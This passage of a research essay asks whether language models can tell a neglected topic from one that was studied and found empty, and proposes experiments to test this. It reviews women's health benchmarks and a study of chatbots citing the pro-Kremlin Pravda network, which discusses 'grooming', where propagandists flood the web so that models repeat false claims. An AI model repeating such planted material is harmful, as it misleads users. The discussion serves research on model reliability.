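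Hung also counted together replies that mean different things. "I do not have access to this data" describes the model's own knowledge, while "This information is not publicly available" and replies that no reliable sources exist are claims about the world outside the model. Those claims were false, because Hung chose statistics that had values in a public dataset. The audit is relevant to whether models notice a gap, but its totals don't show whether the model attributed the gap to its own knowledge or to a lack of public information.

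A better audit would use questions about years before the model's training ended, and would count replies that the model lacks access to a figure separately from replies that no reliable source exists. Suppose the same dataset covered France and Chad, but the model gave the first reply for France and the second for Chad. It would then be presenting its own ignorance as an absence of data for Chad but not for France.

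### Women's health

For decades, medical researchers excluded pregnant women and women of child-bearing age from clinical studies. Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models*, list this among the reasons why most medical data describe men better than women. They add that doctors often missed heart disease in women because people long thought of it as a man's disease, and they cite a review that found women significantly under-represented in heart trials. So if a pregnant woman asks a chatbot whether a drug is safe and it answers "there is no evidence of harm", that could mean that researchers looked for harm and found none, or that they excluded pregnant women from the trials.

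To build their benchmark, Gruber and colleagues had 17 experts write 345 questions, each answered by one randomly chosen model. They kept 96 questions that had drawn a wrong answer, and thirteen models then failed about 60% of these. This failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary questions, because the researchers selected questions that a model had already answered wrongly. The experts had accepted 72% of the answers to the original 345.

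The benchmark sorts errors into eight types, such as wrong doses, outdated guidelines and missed urgency. None covers a wrong or missing explanation of why evidence is lacking. In the example that Gruber and colleagues print, doctors heard two heart tones in a patient with heart failure, a hint that she was pregnant. The model overlooked this and recommended a drug that can harm a fetus.

*WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) tested 22 models on 47 clinical scenarios. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 72.1%. None of the 47 questions it lists is about evidence that is lacking because nobody did the research, and none of its 23 marking criteria specifically rewards a model for pointing out such a gap. The closest question is about the systemic causes of late diagnosis in endometriosis, which concerns delays in care rather than missing studies.

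A reply that calls the evidence thin might earn credit under two of the criteria, on appropriate uncertainty and on evolving evidence, but it could earn the same credit whatever reason it gave, or if it gave none. The marks for uncertainty were also unreliable. Two AI judges scored the replies, and their agreement in this category had a kappa of 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

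The models did worst on a criterion for taking account of social conditions such as income, insurance and race. They met it in 0.7% to 19.1% of replies, depending on the model, although they nearly always recognised urgent cases. This suggests that models seldom bring up structural causes unprompted, even in a field where much has been written about these causes. They might still identify them if a user asked.

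Both benchmarks thus test medical knowledge and judgement. Their designers could also test whether a model knows why evidence is missing, using pairs of questions about drugs in pregnancy. One question would concern a drug whose trials excluded pregnant women, and a reply would earn credit only if it gave this as the reason for the lack of evidence. The other would concern a drug that researchers had studied in many pregnant women without finding harm, and a reply would lose credit if it said that evidence was lacking because trials had excluded them.

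### Topics with few reliable sources

A chatbot that searches the web can run into a data void, a topic with so little reliable material that anyone who writes about it can dominate the search results. Data & Society recalls that when the term came into use, search engines were designed to return something for every query and never warned users that information was scarce. A chatbot that relies on such a search engine may build its answer from whatever comes back.

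In March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of its tests. It suspected "grooming", in which propagandists flood the web with text, hoping models will learn it or find it in a search. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) checked this by asking ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions based on Russian disinformation, repeating each question from both Britain and Switzerland.

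Of the 416 replies, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. All 34 replies that cited one answered questions about obscure claims. The three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, led to no Pravda citations. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does.

The questions do not separate the two explanations well. The researchers wrote five of them to match stories told only by pro-Kremlin sources, and a search for such a story will tend to find those sources whether or not anyone planned it. Propagandists can also fill a void on purpose. The Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material in bulk, including stories that Western media have already covered, and this is better evidence against deliberate targeting.

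One question was whether the Pentagon supervises 13 laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia. Reliable outlets might say nothing about such laboratories because they pay little attention to Armenia, or because none exist. A chatbot that calls the claim unverified has at least recognised that its sources are weak. Of the 30 replies that cited a Pravda site without supporting the claim, about two-thirds either gave a warning of this kind or linked the claim to known disinformation. The rest presented it as one of several conflicting reports. The study therefore offers some evidence about whether chatbots notice a gap in their sources, but Alyukov and colleagues did not ask them why reliable coverage was missing.

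### Experiments that come close

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment that asks a model to tell neglect from genuine absence. Several test neighbouring abilities:

| Work | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Attribute its uncertainty to the question or to its own limits |
| Min and colleagues | Decide whether evidence is complete enough for silence to mean "no" |
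| Fu and colleagues | Find lines that someone removed from a text |
| Salem and colleagues | Find research gaps that a paper states or implies |
| Sahoo | Name the concepts it would need to answer a question |
| *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* | Choose between a treatment effect, "No Difference", "Insufficient Data" and "Uncertain Effect" |

The test based on systematic reviews comes closest, because it has separate answers for a negative result and a lack of data. But "Insufficient Data" is correct whether funders ignored the question or researchers found it impossible to study, and the models don't have to identify which reason applies.

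*Critical Confabulation* (2025) proposes that models search archives for gaps left by slavery and state repression, then suggest several accounts that fit the surviving evidence. This could help historians, but because they already know what caused these gaps, it does not test whether a model can work out why a record is missing.

Tests may be lacking partly because the answers are hard to mark. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compares reviews that three AI tools wrote about the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. It points out that a citation can be marked right or wrong, but judging a proposed research gap takes an expert in the field. To mark claims about the cause of a gap, researchers would need topics whose history they already know.

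### A test with real topics

Part of a suitable test could use existing models and matched pairs of real topics. Both topics in a pair would have a sparse literature, one because hardly anyone had investigated it and the other because researchers had investigated it properly and found little, like the disease whose six most plausible drugs all failed. Two specialists would independently determine why each topic's literature was sparse, using trial registries, funders' records and published reviews. The experimenters would drop any pair on which the specialists disagreed.

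The topics in a pair should have about the same amount of text in the model's training data. Badhe and colleagues note that models recall frequent facts better, so an unmatched pair could differ in what the model had learned as well as in the cause. Researchers can count the relevant documents for a model with public training text, such as OLMo. For a plant, they should count documents that mention it together with fever. Otherwise a common garden flower would seem well covered even if few documents linked it to fever.

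The two topics should also come from the same region and field, because a model could otherwise do well by attributing every gap about a poor country to neglect. To remove cues from the wording, the questions would use a plant's botanical name and avoid words such as "traditional", "overlooked" and "alternative". The researchers could then train a simple classifier on the questions alone and rewrite the questions until the classifier predicted the cause of the gap no better than chance.

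Each model would answer an ordinary question, such as "Does this plant lower fever?" Graders who didn't know why little was known about the topic would note whether the reply said that nobody had tested the plant, that tests had found no effect, or neither. In a separate conversation, the model would estimate the probability that little is known because few people looked. For each pair of topics, it would succeed if it gave the neglected one the higher probability. Guessing would succeed half the time, so a score above about 57% on 200 pairs would be unlikely to be luck.

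As controls, some pairs would include a remedy like laetrile, whose promoters falsely claimed it was being suppressed. Others would include a subject for which documents prove that a company hid or blocked research. A model that believed every allegation, or dismissed every one, would get one of these groups wrong.

If a model succeeded on pairs from different regions but not on pairs from the same region, it would probably be relying on a general belief about regions. Success within regions would be better evidence that the model knew something about the particular topics. But the model might only be repeating a review that complained that nobody had tested the plant. Repeating the review would help a user, but it wouldn't show that the model could infer the cause. Real topics also differ in many ways besides the cause, and researchers can't control for all of them.

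### A test with invented topics

Researchers could avoid these problems by training small models on text about an invented country, because they would control everything the models read about it. Suppose the country has an eastern and a western valley, each with 100 medicinal plants. For each valley, the training text contains a short description of every plant and ten reports of plants that lowered fever in a trial. The same team ran all the trials, never misjudged a plant, and published only its successes. It tested all 100 plants in the eastern valley but only 20 in the western valley, chosen by lot, because its funder paid for no more tests there.

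Now take a plant without a report. If it grows in the east, the team tested it and it failed. In the west, 90 plants have no report: 10 that failed and 80 that nobody tested. The probability that nobody tested this one is therefore 80/90, or about 89%. Half of the 20 tested plants worked, so the probability that it lowers fever is about

(80 × 0.5) / 90 = 0.44

The model is given as many reports about an eastern plant as about a western one, but it should assign the eastern plant a 0% chance of working and the western plant a 44% chance. Keeping the number of reports equal has a side effect: more of the western plants work. The main question should therefore be whether anyone has tested the plant, with the question about fever second.

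A second set of documents would swap the valleys' histories, so that the team tested every plant in the west and only 20 in the east. Everything else would stay the same, including the ten reports from each valley. The researchers would train one copy of a small model on each set and ask both copies about the same plants. Both copies would have read identical descriptions of each plant, so any consistent difference in their answers would have to come from the swapped histories.

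Small models may be unable to combine facts from separate documents, and this task requires them to connect where a plant grows with how the team worked there. The researchers should therefore include neutral questions that require the same kind of connection, such as which river runs through the valley where a plant grows. They should also describe the team's work in many wordings, since models often can't use a fact that appears in only one.

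Three additions would make the test harder to pass by a shortcut:

- **No history.** A third copy would train on documents that don't mention how many plants the team tested. Neglect and absence would then leave the same text, and the copy should answer that it can't tell.
- **Complaints.** In each valley, the sellers of ten plants without reports would complain that the authorities had refused to test them. In the valley where the team tested everything, the complaint would be false. In the other, the researchers would assign it to untested plants, so it would be true.
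- **Lost reports.** For a few plants, the researchers would remove the trial reports before training but leave references to them in other documents. The right answer would be that someone tested the plant and that the model has not read the result. This would separate a loss in the training data from a lack of research.

The possible results would have different explanations:

| Result | What it would show |
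|---|---|
| The twin copies give the same answers about each plant | They rely on the plant's description or the amount of text, and not on the cause |
| The twins' answers differ correctly, and the copy without a history is unsure | The models infer a cause from evidence and recognise when they have none |
| The twins' answers differ correctly, but the copy without a history confidently names a cause | The models can use evidence of a cause, but invent a cause when they lack evidence |
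| A copy answers the river questions correctly but not the questions about testing | It can connect facts, but does not apply this to gaps in its knowledge |
| A copy fails both kinds of question | It is too weak for the test to show anything about awareness |
| A copy blames neglect wherever sellers complain | It treats a complaint as proof |
| A copy names the right cause when asked, but answers the fever question the same way for both valleys | It knows the cause but does not use it |

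If the copies failed, the researchers could train them on questions and correct answers about several other invented countries and test them again on this one. Success would show that a model can learn the skill and apply it to new subjects, even if ordinary training doesn't produce it. If the copies still failed, they might only be too small. To find out, the researchers could train a large open model further on the same documents and ask it the same questions.
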